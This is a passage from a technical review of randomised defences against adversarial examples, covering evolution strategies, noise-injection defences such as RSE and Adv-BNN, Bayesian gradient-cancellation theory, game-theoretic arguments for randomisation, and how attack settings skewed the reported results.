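is the Fisher information matrix, and the best direction is $F^{-1}\nabla_\theta J$. For the one-variable Gaussian, $F$ is diagonal with entries $1/\sigma^2$ and $2/\sigma^2$. Dividing by them turns the two contributions into $f(z)\,\sigma\epsilon$ and $f(z)\,\sigma(\epsilon^2-1)/2$, which shrink along with the noise.

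A full covariance matrix is too large for a neural network, since it has about $d^2/2$ separate entries for $d$ weights. Wierstra and colleagues also describe a separable version in which each variable has its own mean and standard deviation. Adv-BNN uses the same factorised Gaussian. In 2017 Salimans and colleagues simplified NES further for reinforcement learning by fixing the standard deviation and updating only the mean. In deep learning, "evolution strategies" (ES) now usually refers to this version.

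### One expected loss and two estimates of its gradient

When NES is used to train a network, the candidate is the weight vector $w$ and the score is the negative training loss. NES then minimises $\mathbb{E}_{w \sim q}[\ell(w)]$, the expected loss over networks whose weights are drawn from a Gaussian $q$. The same quantity is the data term in the training objective of a variational Bayesian neural network.

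The two methods differ in how they estimate the gradient, and a network with a single weight is enough to show this. Suppose the loss is $w^2$, the mean is 1 and the noise has standard deviation 0.1. The expected loss is $\mu^2 + \sigma^2 = 1.01$, and its derivative with respect to the mean is $2\mu = 2$. Now draw $\epsilon = 1$ and its mirror image $\epsilon = -1$, which give weights of 1.1 and 0.9. NES needs only the two losses, 1.21 and 0.81:

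$$\frac{1.21 - 0.81}{2 \times 0.1} = 2 .$$

Variational training backpropagates through each sampled network instead. The derivative of $w^2$ is $2w$, so the two gradients are 2.2 and 1.8, and their average is also 2.

The estimates agree here because the two draws are $+1$ and $-1$. They give NES estimates of $1.21/0.1 = 12.1$ and $-0.81/0.1 = -8.1$, which average to 2 but are useless individually. Salimans and colleagues also used mirrored pairs, and *A Scalable Finite Difference Method for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that ES then approximates a central difference, the textbook way to measure a slope from two nearby points. Pairing removes much of the noise but not all. For a general draw $\epsilon$, the paired estimate is $2\epsilon^2$, which equals 2 only on average, whereas the paired backpropagated gradients average exactly 2 for every draw.

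With millions of weights, evolution strategies estimate the gradient far less accurately than backpropagation, because each loss is one number for the whole network while backpropagation gives a derivative for every weight. Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026) calculated the error for a reward that changes linearly with the weights in *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*. An update built from $N$ perturbations of $d$ weights has a component along the gradient and a random component at right angles to it that is about $\sqrt{(d-1)/N}$ times as long. For a ResNet-18 with 11.2 million parameters and 30 perturbations, the random component is about 600 times as long. The two would be equally long only with about 11 million perturbations per update.

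ES can still make progress because the expected length of the useful component does not depend on the number of random directions. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (2025) notes that studies have fine-tuned language models with around a hundred perturbations per update, but finds that training a model from scratch requires large populations. Backpropagation is the obvious choice for an image classifier because its loss is differentiable.

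### Where the methods differ

The fixed-noise version of ES resembles each defence in some respects:

| | Evolution strategies | RSE | Adv-BNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place of the noise | Weights | Pixels and signals between layers | Weights |
| Size of the noise | Set by hand | Set by hand | Learned for each weight |
| Training data | Unmodified | Unmodified | Attacked by PGD |
| Penalty on the distribution | None | None | KL divergence from the prior |
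| Gradient estimate | From losses alone | Backpropagation | Backpropagation |
| Prediction | Usually the mean network | Average over noisy passes | Average over sampled networks |

Both NES and Adv-BNN use KL divergence. In NES it limits how far one step can move the search distribution, but nothing ties the distribution to its starting point, while in Adv-BNN it is a permanent penalty that keeps the noise from vanishing. In the one-weight example, the derivative of the expected loss with respect to $\sigma$ is $2\sigma = 0.2$, so gradient descent shrinks the noise unless something opposes it. Lehman, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *ES Is More Than Just a Traditional Finite-Difference Approximator*, warn that a search which controls its own noise can appear robust simply by making that noise trivial. Something similar happened to most of the noise coefficients in Parametric Noise Injection.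 Fixing the noise level, as Salimans and colleagues did, prevents the search from shrinking it.

Users of ES normally discard the cloud after training and deploy the mean network. That network can perform poorly even when the average reward over the cloud is high, as Lehman and colleagues showed with an artificial two-variable problem. The reward formed a smooth hill with a hole at the top, where the reward was zero. With a standard deviation of 0.16, ES placed its mean in the middle of the hole, because most samples landed on the high ground around it. When the standard deviation was 0.002, ES stopped at the edge of the hole, as ordinary gradient ascent did.

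Deploying the mean network also removes any protection that random draws provided. A white-box attacker faces one fixed function and can compute $\nabla_x \ell$ by backpropagation, even if the network was trained without it. Gradient-free training does allow the use of networks that have no useful gradient. *Accuracy of TextFooler black box adversarial attacks* (2024), for instance, concerns networks that are trained by random coordinate search over their weights and whose hidden units output only a sign. The derivative of such a unit is zero almost everywhere, so a failed gradient attack on it would be a case of obfuscated gradients.

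### Tolerance of changed weights

We have good reason to expect ES to find networks that tolerate changes to their weights. In the one-weight example, the expected loss exceeds the loss at the mean by 0.01, and in general the excess is about half the noise variance times the curvature of the loss. Suppose one valley of the loss has a minimum of 0 and a second derivative of 100, while another has a minimum of 0.1 and a second derivative of 2. With $\sigma = 0.1$, the expected loss is 0.5 at the bottom of the first valley and 0.11 at the bottom of the second. Ordinary gradient descent may settle in either valley, but the ES objective is lower in the second, which is wider.

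Lehman and colleagues tested this on a simulated humanoid robot that learns to walk. They trained the same 167,000-weight network separately with ES, with a genetic algorithm that keeps and mutates the best 5% of its population, and with TRPO, a gradient-based reinforcement learning method. They took networks that scored about 6,000, made 1,000 randomly perturbed copies of each, and divided the median score of the copies by the score of the original. Over ten networks per method, those trained with ES kept significantly more of their performance than the others ($p < 0.01$).

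The test noise had a standard deviation of 0.02, the same as ES had used in training. The genetic algorithm had trained with much weaker mutations of 0.00224, because larger ones made it unstable, and TRPO had trained without random weight changes. Lehman and colleagues partly addressed this mismatch by also testing the genetic algorithm's networks at 0.00224, where they still did worse than the ES networks did at 0.02. The experiment supports the claim that training on weight noise produces tolerance of it. Lehman and colleagues only speculated about whether that tolerance extends to other disturbances, such as noise in the environment.

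The later paper *Evolution Strategies Converges to Finite Differences* (2020) proves that the ES gradient approaches a finite-difference gradient as the number of samples grows. The finite differences in this proof use the same Gaussian perturbations as ES and differ only in subtracting the score of the unperturbed network. In the one-weight example, this subtraction changes the separate estimates from 12.1 and −8.1 to 2.1 and 1.9, with the same average. This result and that of Lehman and colleagues can both hold, because Lehman and colleagues contrasted ES with finite differences that use tiny perturbations.

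### Evolution strategies for language models

ES returned to prominence when Qiu, Gan and colleagues used it to fine-tune all the weights of language models with only 30 perturbed copies per update (*Evolution Strategies at Scale*, 2025). On Countdown, a puzzle that asks for an arithmetic expression with a given value, ES raised the accuracy of a three-billion-parameter Qwen model from 10.0% to 60.5%. The best result with GRPO, a widely used reinforcement-learning method, was 32.5%. Qiu and colleagues call ES more robust than reinforcement learning, meaning that it worked on every base model they tried.

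Dailey and colleagues' findings complicate the view that ES searches for wide valleys. They perturbed a Qwen model 300 times at several noise levels before, during and after ES training. Before training, the noise barely changed the average reward. After 500 updates on small Sudoku puzzles, copies perturbed at the training noise level scored several standard deviations below the unperturbed model, so the model had become less tolerant of weight noise. It kept improving even when every perturbed copy was worse than it, because the update weights each perturbation by its copy's score relative to the average of the copies, not relative to the unperturbed model. These results don't refute Lehman and colleagues, since before training the model had little Sudoku skill to lose, and the comparison was not with a gradient-trained model of equal skill. But they show that ES can improve a network without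 making it tolerate the noise it trained on.

*Aligned but Fragile* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026), by a different team from the inventors of RSE, studies a problem closer to security. The team first trained a Llama model by backpropagation to refuse harmful requests, then added a short stage that used the paired estimate from the one-weight example. When they compressed the weights to 4 bits, the added stage reduced the share of harmful requests that succeeded from 9.0% to 6.7% by one measure and from 13.7% to 8.3% by another. It made almost no difference under random weight noise, the disturbance most like the one in training. A version that updated only the most sensitive layers did slightly better under weight noise on two of three measures and slightly worse on the third. The harmful requests were not optimised against the model, so these figures provide little evidence of how it would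 withstand an attacker who searches for the worst input.

Researchers disagree about how well models tuned with evolution strategies (ES) retain their other skills. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) found that ES moved the weights about 1,000 times as far as GRPO did and that performance on an earlier skill got worse. In *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*, Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found that most skills survived under suitable settings, and they attributed the earlier result to overfitting to a small training set.

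### The missing test with adversarial inputs

No published experiment appears to have trained a network with evolution strategies and then measured its robust accuracy under PGD or a comparable attack. *Adversarial Robustness Assessment of NeuroEvolution Approaches* (2022) tested CIFAR-10 networks whose architectures evolution had chosen, and white-box attacks generally reduced their accuracy to zero or close to it. Those results don't establish how robust a network would be if evolution strategies trained its weights.

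Studies of game-playing agents are relevant to the question but don't settle it. *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (2017) attacked agents trained on four Atari games with three gradient-based methods. All the agents were vulnerable, but those trained with TRPO and one other method seemed more resistant, so the choice of training method may matter. Behzadan and Munir (2017), in *Whatever Does Not Kill Deep Reinforcement Learning, Makes It Stronger*, included agents that explored by adding noise to their weights, but the improved resistance they found to later attacks came from training under adversarial perturbations. Evolution strategies are also used to craft black-box attacks, and *Evolution Attack On Neural Networks* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2019) compared several variants for this purpose.

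The missing experiment would be simple to design. Researchers would train the same small classifier once with ES and once with backpropagation until both were equally accurate, then run the same white-box attack on each. Tolerance of weight noise doesn't show how a classifier would fare against that attack, because ES changes the weights at random, while an attacker changes the input in the most damaging direction.

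## Theoretical arguments for and against randomised defences

A theory of RSE has to explain why training on random changes to an image should help against the worst possible change. Liu and colleagues claim that training with noise layers is equivalent to penalising the network's Lipschitz constant. The loss has Lipschitz constant $L$ if

$$|\ell(x) - \ell(\tilde{x})| \le L\,\|x - \tilde{x}\|$$

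for every pair of images. No perturbation of length $r$ can then raise the loss by more than $Lr$, whichever attack produced it. A low enough $L$ would therefore give real robustness.

### From noise to curvature

Write $\ell(\epsilon)$ for the loss on one image when the noise is $\epsilon$. For weak noise, a second-order Taylor expansion gives

$$\ell(\epsilon) \approx \ell(0) + \epsilon^\top \nabla \ell(0) + \tfrac12\, \epsilon^\top H \epsilon ,$$

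where $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. Averaging over the noise removes the linear term, because every entry of $\epsilon$ has mean zero. In the quadratic term, $\mathbb{E}[\epsilon_i \epsilon_j]$ is zero for two different entries and $\sigma^2$ for an entry with itself, so only the diagonal of $H$ remains:

$$\mathbb{E}[\ell(\epsilon)] \approx \ell(0) + \frac{\sigma^2}{2}\operatorname{tr}(H).$$

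Training with weak noise therefore adds a penalty on curvature to the ordinary loss. But RSE's noise, with $\sigma = 0.2$, moves a CIFAR-10 image by a Euclidean distance of about 11, and an expansion around the original image may be inaccurate that far away.

Liu and colleagues assume that the loss is convex in order to relate the trace to a Lipschitz constant $L$. The trace then lies between the largest entry of $H$ and $d$ times that entry, where $d$ is the number of noise variables. They then replace the trace with $L$ and conclude that the noisy loss is roughly the ordinary loss plus $\tfrac{\sigma^2}{2}L$.

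Neither step holds for neural networks in general. A network's loss is not a convex function of its input. If it curves upwards by 100 in one direction and downwards by 100 in another, the trace and the penalty are both zero. The substitution is also wrong because second derivatives measure how fast the gradient changes, while the Lipschitz constant depends on how large the gradient is. For example, $\ell(x) = 5x$ has a Lipschitz constant of 5 but no curvature, so the noise penalty would be the same if the slope were 500.

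A weaker claim does hold, because cross-entropy is itself curved. Take a two-class classifier with score $s = \sum_j w_j x_j$ that gives the correct class the probability $p = 1/(1+e^{-s})$. Its trace with respect to the pixels is

$$\operatorname{tr}(H) = p(1-p)\sum_j w_j^2 .$$

Pixel noise therefore penalises large weights, but the penalty is small on images that the classifier already labels correctly with high confidence, because it is scaled by $p(1-p)$, which is about 0.01 at $p = 0.99$. The penalty also depends on the sum of the squared weights, which is the wrong measure of vulnerability to an attacker who may change every pixel slightly.

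### A linear example

Suppose this classifier has 3,072 inputs, as for a CIFAR-10 image, and every weight is $+0.01$ or $-0.01$. A positive score means a correct answer. An attacker with a radius of 8/255 moves each pixel value in the direction that lowers the score, which shifts it by

$$\gamma \sum_j |w_j| = \frac{8}{255} \times 3072 \times 0.01 \approx 0.96 .$$

Gaussian noise with $\sigma = 0.1$ on every pixel value changes the score by a random amount with standard deviation

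$$\sigma \sqrt{\sum_j w_j^2} = 0.1 \times 0.01 \times \sqrt{3072} \approx 0.055 .$$

The noise changes a typical pixel more than the attack does, but most of the noise's effects cancel, while the attacker's changes all add up. The noise would have to deviate by about 17 standard deviations to have the same effect as the attack.

If an image has a score of 0.5, noise will almost never make the score negative, but the attack lowers it to −0.46. Averaging over noisy predictions does not help, because the noise has mean zero and the attacked image's average score is still −0.46. The training penalty also hardly reflects this vulnerability, since at a score of 0.5 the noise adds less than 0.0004 to the loss of 0.474, while the attack doubles the loss to 0.95. For a typical draw of noise to shift the score as much as the attack does, the noise would need a standard deviation of about 1.74, on pixels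 that only range from 0 to 1.

Classifiers with the same penalty can also differ greatly in how vulnerable they are. A classifier with a single non-zero weight of 0.554 has the same sum of squared weights as the one above, so pixel noise disturbs both equally. But the attacker can shift the single-weight classifier's score by only 0.017, about one fifty-fifth as much as the other's.

This example does not prove that RSE has no robustness, because deep networks aren't linear and strong noise in many layers may change what they learn. But networks are roughly linear close to an image, so the gap between random and worst-case changes applies to them there too. *Geometrically Constrained Learning I* (2026), a work on learning robust classifiers with guarantees, describes a related limit. Averaging over noise can remove the small regions of wrong answers around an image, but for nonlinear classifiers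 the noise needed to do this also introduces a lot of error.

### Noise in the weights

Adv-BNN adds noise to the weights, so the effect on a linear score depends on the image $x$. If each weight has independent noise with standard deviation $\tau$, the score has standard deviation $\tau\|x\|$. An image whose pixel values are all 0.5 has a length of about 27.7, so $\tau = 0.002$ gives the score a standard deviation of about 0.055, the same as the pixel noise did. Adv-BNN's prior for CIFAR-10 has a standard deviation of 0.05, and setting $\tau$ to that value raises the score's standard deviation to about 1.4.

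The size of the weights does not appear in $\tau\|x\|$. Doubling every weight doubles the attacker's shift to 1.93 but leaves the disturbance from weight noise unchanged. The curvature penalty is now

$$\frac{\tau^2}{2}\, p(1-p)\, \|x\|^2 ,$$

and it depends on the weights only through $p$. Training can lower it by making correct scores larger, and larger weights are one way to do that. In a deep network, later layers amplify the noise from earlier ones, so the penalty does restrain some weights. It still does not measure sensitivity to the pixels. Adv-BNN's KL term and its adversarial training do reduce that sensitivity, but a network with fixed weights can have both, the first in the form of weight decay.

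### Gradients that cancel under the posterior

A different argument applies to true Bayesian neural networks. Carbone, Laurenti and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Gradient-Based Attacks*, claim that in a certain limit the expected gradient vanishes:

$$\mathbb{E}_{w \sim p(w \mid D)}\big[\nabla_x \ell(f(x;w), y)\big] = 0$$

for almost every image $x$ that the data distribution can produce. An attacker who averages the gradient over the posterior would then have no direction to follow.

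The theorem starts from the idea that real images occupy only a thin surface, the data manifold, in the space of all possible pixel settings. Most settings look like static. Carbone and colleagues assume that this surface is smooth, that the training set is infinite, and that the network is so wide that training reaches zero loss everywhere on the surface. They also assume a prior that favours no weights over others, and predictions that average over the true posterior. The argument then has three steps:

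1. Every network in the posterior has zero loss on the whole surface. Moving along the surface leaves the loss at zero, so any gradient must point off it. If the data filled the whole space, there would be no direction off the surface and no gradient.
2. Take a network whose gradient at $x$ is $v$. A wide enough network can represent almost any function, so there is another that gives the same answers everywhere on the surface but has gradient $-v$ at $x$.
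3. Both networks fit the data perfectly and the prior does not favour either, so they have equal weight in the posterior and their gradients cancel.

In a toy example, the data lie on the horizontal axis of a plane, so the vertical coordinate $v$ is always zero, and each network computes $f(u,v) = u + av$. The data therefore contain no information about $a$. If the prior on $a$ is symmetric around zero, the posterior is too, so the average vertical slope is zero even though almost every individual network has a nonzero vertical slope.

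The pairing in step 2 does not prove the cancellation in step 3. If nine networks have slope $+1$ and all share the same partner with slope $-1$, every network has an opposite, but the average slope over the ten is 0.8. For the gradients to cancel, the posterior must give the *set* of networks with gradient $v$ the same total probability as the set with gradient $-v$. Bortolussi, Carbone and colleagues state this requirement in the later journal version, *On the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Adversarial Attacks* (2022), and describe the earlier result as a conjecture.

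Their new proof replaces the pairing with a calculation. As a Bayesian network with independent Gaussian priors becomes infinitely wide, it turns into a Gaussian process, whose average prediction has the form

$$m(x) = \sum_i c_i\, K(x, x_i).$$

Here the $x_i$ are the training images, the coefficients $c_i$ depend on the training data, and the kernel $K$ measures how similar two images are. For ordinary fully connected networks, $K$ depends only on the lengths of the two images and their dot product. Bortolussi and colleagues assume that the data lie on a linear subspace, which is a flat surface through the origin. A perturbation $v$ perpendicular to this surface leaves all the dot products $x \cdot x_i$ unchanged and changes the squared length from $\|x\|^2$ to $\|x\|^2 + \|v\|^2$. The gradient of $\|v\|^2$ is zero at $v = 0$, so $m$ has no slope in any direction perpendicular to the surface.

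This proof works with any number of training images, though with a finite number the gradient along the surface may not vanish. It also assumes that the images lie on a flat surface, which real photographs do not. Bortolussi and colleagues expect the result to hold approximately on curved surfaces, because for many kernels only nearby training images influence the prediction, but they don't prove this.

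### From a zero gradient to a finite distance

A zero gradient does not rule out adversarial examples, because it describes only infinitely small changes and an attacker makes finite ones. Suppose the averaged score at distance $r$ from the surface is $0.5 - r^2$. Its slope at $r = 0$ is zero, as the theorem requires, but the score turns negative at $r \approx 0.71$. A perturbation within 8/255 can have a length of up to 1.74 on CIFAR-10, so an adversarial example exists. FGSM would not find a direction to follow, because it computes its gradient at the original image. PGD usually starts from a random point inside the allowed region, where the slope is $-2r$ and following it leads directly to the adversarial example.

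The same algebra gives a stronger result for some kernels. With the squared-exponential kernel $K(x,x') = \exp(-\|x-x'\|^2/2l^2)$ and data on a flat surface, a perturbation $v$ off the surface multiplies the average prediction by $\exp(-\|v\|^2/2l^2)$, so the prediction shrinks towards zero but never changes sign. A two-class classifier that uses this sign would resist perturbations off the surface of any size, whichever attack produced them. This robustness depends on the form of the kernel and does not follow from a zero gradient alone. The kernels of wide neural networks have a different form, and when Bortolussi and colleagues plotted the slope for one of them, it was zero on the surface but not away from it.

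Carbone and colleagues also point out that, outside the limit, averaged gradients may be tiny without being zero. This is a weakness because FGSM uses only the sign of each gradient entry, so an entry of one millionth works as well as an entry of one, provided the sign is right.

The cancellation also applies only to the mean gradient. Bortolussi and colleagues stress that the gradients of individual networks still vary and that each sampled network can be vulnerable. In the toy case, if $a$ has a standard deviation of 1, the average slope over ten sampled networks still has a standard deviation of about 0.32.

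Neither RSE nor Adv-BNN meets the theorem's conditions. RSE has no distribution over its weights. Adv-BNN has one, but it is a product of independent Gaussians fitted to attacked images, and the proof does not imply that gradients cancel under it. Carbone and colleagues hoped that approximations to the posterior would keep some of the protection, and their experiments on small image datasets were encouraging. They also warned that there is no rigorous test of how close a real network is to the limit. They expect no protection from bootstrapping, which trains each network on a resampled dataset, because the networks differ along the surface rather than in directions off it.

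### One draw or an average of many

A randomised classifier can either draw one network and return its label, or average the outputs of many draws and return the class with the highest average. If an attacked image in a two-class problem fools 40% of the possible networks, a single draw is wrong 40% of the time, but a majority vote over 50 draws is wrong about 6% of the time. If the image fools 60% of the networks, a single draw is wrong 60% of the time and the vote about 90%. With more draws, the vote's error rate approaches 0% in the first case and 100% in the second.

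RSE and Adv-BNN average probabilities instead of counting votes, with a similar effect. If the probability of the correct class varies between draws with a standard deviation of 0.2, its average over 50 draws varies by only about 0.03. The defence thus comes close to the fixed function

$$F(x) = \mathbb{E}_w[p(y \mid x, w)],$$

and whatever protection came from unpredictable answers largely disappears. Even a classifier that returns single draws has such a function behind it, since *PopSkipJump* (2021) notes that fixed class probabilities at each input define every randomised classifier.

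The gradient of $F$ is the average of the gradients of the individual networks. A white-box attacker can estimate it by drawing networks at random and averaging their gradients, which is how expectation over transformation (EOT) works. Averaging over 100 draws reduces the random part of the gradient to a tenth. The noise therefore means an attack needs more computation, but doesn't prevent it. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) used EOT to break a defence that randomly resized and padded each image, although the defence's inventors had considered an attack over the larger set of random choices computationally impossible.

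Averaging may still help if $F$ is a more robust function than a single network. That benefit does not depend on secrecy, so a deterministic classifier can have it too. *Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) gives a general method for removing the randomness from classifiers that add noise to their input while keeping their performance.

Averaging classifiers' outputs can also give a worse result than using any one of them. In *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*, Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023) prove that an ensemble that randomly draws one classifier for each prediction is never less robust than its worst member. They show that this guarantee does not hold for averages, using a counterexample with two linear classifiers. A similar problem can arise when two networks classify two attacked images, A and B, into two classes. One network gives the correct class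 a probability of 0.6 on A and 0.1 on B, and the other gives it 0.1 on A and 0.6 on B. Each network classifies one image correctly, and so does a random draw on average. The averaged probability of the correct class is 0.35 on both images, so the average misclassifies both.

A defence that uses a single random draw per prediction is vulnerable to repeated attempts. An image that fools the classifier 30% of the time has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts.

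### Randomisation as a strategy in a game

The best-known theoretical case for randomised defences concerns predictions made with a single random draw of the classifier. *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks* (Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues, 2020) treats two-class classification as a game. The defender picks a classifier, and the attacker picks a rule that moves each input by at most a set distance. The attacker gains whatever the defender loses. A pure Nash equilibrium would be a pairing of one classifier with one attack in which neither player could gain by changing only their own choice.

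Pinot and colleagues penalise the attacker for moving inputs, either by a fixed amount $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 for each input moved or in proportion to the distance. They prove that no pure equilibrium exists in either version. The penalty leads the attacker to move only the inputs whose classification they can change. With the fixed penalty, the attack moves all positive examples out of a strip on the positive side of the boundary, leaving only the negative examples that were already there. The defender's best reply is to relabel the strip as negative. The old attack is then no longer the best one, so the two strategies are not an equilibrium. Pinot and colleagues conclude that adversarial training can never produce a perfect defence.

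Their second theorem shows that a mixture can do better. Let $h_1$ be any deterministic classifier and $h_2$ the best reply to the optimal attack on it. A defender who uses $h_1$ with probability $\alpha$ and $h_2$ otherwise suffers a strictly lower loss than with $h_1$ alone, if

$$\max(\lambda, 1-\lambda) < \alpha < 1 .$$

A small illustrated example in their paper shows the trade-off. The attacker can succeed on 8 points against the original classifier and on 7 after adversarial training, which prevents 5 attacks but allows 4 new ones. Mixing two classifiers equally makes 6 of the original attacks succeed only half the time and leaves 2 unchanged. It also adds 3 new attacks that succeed half the time, so the attacker succeeds on an average of $3 + 2 + 1.5 = 6.5$ points.

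The condition on $\alpha$ ensures that an attack that fools only $h_2$ succeeds with probability $1-\alpha$, which is less than its penalty $\lambda$, so the attacker has no incentive to make it. The threat model that researchers use to measure robust accuracy has no penalty for perturbations within the radius. As $\lambda$ falls to zero, the lower limit on $\alpha$ rises to 1, and the weight on $h_2$ falls to zero. The theorem also assumes that both classes can occur at every possible input, which is implausible for photographs of ships and trucks.

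On CIFAR-10, Pinot and colleagues used an adversarially trained network 80% of the time and a second network, trained on attacks against the first, 20% of the time. Accuracy under PGD was 55%, compared with 42% for adversarial training alone. Because there were only two networks, they could compute the attacker's average exactly. Even so, Dbouk and Shanbhag report that later studies found existing methods of building such ensembles more vulnerable than their inventors had claimed.

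### When mixing helps against a free attacker

*Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (2021) proves that, without an attacker, randomising cannot lower the smallest achievable risk, because a mixture's risk is the average of its members' risks, which cannot be lower than the smallest of them. Randomising can lower it against an attacker, who must choose one perturbation before a classifier is drawn from the mixture.

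Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification*, measure how much this helps when attacks within the radius are free. For a given image, let $V$ be the probability of drawing a classifier that some allowed perturbation fools, and let $M$ be the largest probability of error that any single perturbation can achieve. They call $V - M$ the matching penny gap, after a game in which a player loses by being predictable. If $R$ denotes the risk under attack, then

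$$R(\text{mixture}) = \mathbb{E}_h[R(h)] - \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}[V - M].$$

Suppose two equally likely networks are both vulnerable on an image, but to different perturbations. Then $V = 1$ and $M = \tfrac12$, so the mixture halves the attacker's success on that image. If one perturbation fools both networks, the gap $V - M$ is zero and mixing does not help. The mixture beats the best single classifier only if the average gap exceeds the difference between the members' average risk and the best classifier's risk, so weak members can cancel the benefit. In an example with four data points, no linear classifier achieves a risk below 1/3, but an equal mixture of two linear classifiers achieves 1/4.

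However, the same paper proves that for every randomised classifier with two classes, some deterministic classifier does at least as well under attack. Let $q(x)$ be the probability that the randomised classifier answers "class 1". Picking a threshold $t$ uniformly between 0 and 1 and answering "class 1" whenever $q(x) > t$ gives the same random behaviour. On an image of class 1, the perturbation that lowers $q$ the most is the best attack against every threshold, so the matching penny gap between thresholds is zero. The randomised classifier's risk therefore equals the average risk of the threshold classifiers, and at least one of them is no worse than that average.

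The better classifier may be more complicated than the members of the mixture, so this result is consistent with the four-point example. It also need not be the majority rule. The theorem guarantees that some threshold works, but that threshold may differ from one half, which is what a defence always uses when it averages its predictions in a two-class problem.

These two-class results differ from those of Pinot and colleagues mainly because the attacker is no longer penalised for attacking. *On the Existence of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier (Extended Version)* (2021) proves that an optimal deterministic classifier exists under attack, and the threshold result implies that no randomised classifier can beat it in the two-class game without a penalty on attacks.

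### More than two classes

The threshold argument relies on a single number that orders all inputs, and there is no such number with three classes. *Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification* (Heredia, Sammut and colleagues, 2025) uses graph theory to show that randomisation can help in the multiclass setting even when every deterministic classifier is allowed. The paper identifies three conditions on the structure of the data that are necessary for any gain, and constructs distributions where the gain is large.

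In a simple example, three equally likely images of different classes lie at the corners of an equilateral triangle with sides of length 1, and the attacker can move an image by a Euclidean distance of up to 0.55. The attacker can move any two of the images to a common point, but no point is within reach of all three. A deterministic classifier must assign each shared point to one class, so it can protect only one image, and its risk is 2/3. A randomised classifier can choose either of the two classes with equal probability at each shared point, which limits the attacker's success rate to 1/2 on every image.

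The triangle does not work if the limit applies to each pixel separately, because the reachable regions are then boxes, and boxes that overlap in pairs always have a point in common. A ring of five images works if neighbours belong to different classes and each region overlaps only those of its two neighbours. A deterministic classifier can protect at most two of the five images, for a risk of 3/5, while randomising evenly between the two classes at each shared point again gives 1/2. The ring needs at least three classes, because two classes cannot alternate around an odd number of images.

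On CIFAR-10 this effect is probably small. At a radius of 8/255, two images can reach a common point only if none of their 3,072 colour values differs by more than 16/255, and photographs from different classes are rarely that similar. If randomisation makes a large difference there, the more likely reason is that a network of a given size cannot represent the best deterministic classifier or that training does not find it. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues prove that with two classes, mixing classifiers gives no improvement if the family of classifiers is closed under unions and intersections of decision regions. Networks of one fixed size generally don't meet this condition, because the union of two regions may need a larger network. A mixture of small networks may therefore perform better than any single small network but worse than a single larger one.

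In related problems, too, the value of randomisation depends on the setting. In strategic classification, people change their data to obtain a favourable decision, for example on a loan. *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers* (2025) gives sufficient conditions under which the best randomised classifier beats the best deterministic one. *Robust Learning with Optimal Error* (2026) studies learning from data that an adversary has corrupted. Randomised predictions can reduce the error, but a deterministic classifier can achieve about the same error if no single input has much of the probability.

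## What the inventors' own experiments showed

Theory doesn't establish how much randomness helps on real images, so the case for RSE and Adv-BNN relied on experiments. The inventors reported large gains for both, but those gains depend heavily on how they attacked the networks.

### RSE under the Carlini-Wagner attack

Liu and colleagues tested RSE with an untargeted Carlini-Wagner attack, in which any wrong class counts as a success. They assumed the attacker knew about the noise and adapted the attack's objective to it. The table gives the percentage of CIFAR-10 test images that VGG-16 still classified correctly at five values of the attack's constant $c$.

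| Constant $c$ | RSE | Capped activations and noisy training images | Defensive distillation | Adversarial training with FGSM | No defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 90.00 | 75.06 | 49.88 | 27.00 | 30.38 |
| 0.03 | 86.06 | 47.93 | 17.69 | 9.81 | 8.93 |
| 0.06 | 79.44 | 30.94 | 4.56 | 4.13 | 5.06 |
| 0.1 | 67.19 | 20.69 | 3.13 | 3.69 | 3.56 |
| 0.2 | 34.75 | 13.50 | 1.44 | 1.44 | 2.19 |

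At $c = 0.03$, RSE kept 86.06% accuracy, compared with 8.93% for the undefended network and 47.93% for the next-best defence in the table. The table includes adversarial training only in its weak one-step form, which did about as badly as no defence. Liu and colleagues compared RSE with PGD adversarial training in a separate graph and acknowledged that PGD training did slightly better, but they argued for RSE because it took much less time to train.

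### Why a fixed $c$ is not a fixed radius

If $c$ is small, the Carlini-Wagner attack may give up on an image even though an adversarial example lies close by. Suppose that $h$, the lead of the correct class, starts at $h_0$ and falls at a constant rate $g$ as the image moves a distance $r$ towards the boundary between classes. The attacker then minimises

$$r^2 + c\,(h_0 - g r),$$

and the best distance is $r = cg/2$. The boundary is at distance $d = h_0/g$, so the attack reaches it only if

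$$c \ge \frac{2d}{g}.$$

With $d = 0.2$ and $g = 10$, the attack needs $c = 0.04$. Halving all the network's outputs before they become probabilities leaves every decision and the distance to the boundary unchanged, but $g$ falls to 5 and the attack needs $c = 0.08$. A tester using $c = 0.06$ would call the original network broken and the rescaled one robust, although the same images fool both. A network trained under heavy noise may well have flatter outputs, in which case a fixed $c$ would make it look more robust than it is.

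The attack's confidence setting, $\kappa$, causes a related problem. With $\kappa = 0$, the attack stops as soon as the wrong class's score matches the correct one's, and a randomised network may classify the same image correctly on its next random draw. Jeddi and colleagues varied $\kappa$ when they tested Learn2Perturb and other defences. At $\kappa = 0$, Learn2Perturb kept 83.6% accuracy, about the same as on unattacked images, but at $\kappa = 5$ it kept only 34.8%. Adv-BNN fell from 78.9% to 16.0% and Parametric Noise Injection (PNI) from 66.9% to 0.8%. An adversarially trained network with fixed weights scored 0% at every setting.

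Rakin and colleagues point out that this attack has no limit on distortion and should normally succeed against any defence. Those zeros are therefore not evidence that adversarial training is useless, and the average distortion the attack needs is more informative. By that measure PNI had little or no advantage over adversarial training. The attack needed a Euclidean distortion of 1.97 against both defences on a widened ResNet-20, and 2.63 against PNI and 2.39 against adversarial training on ResNet-18.

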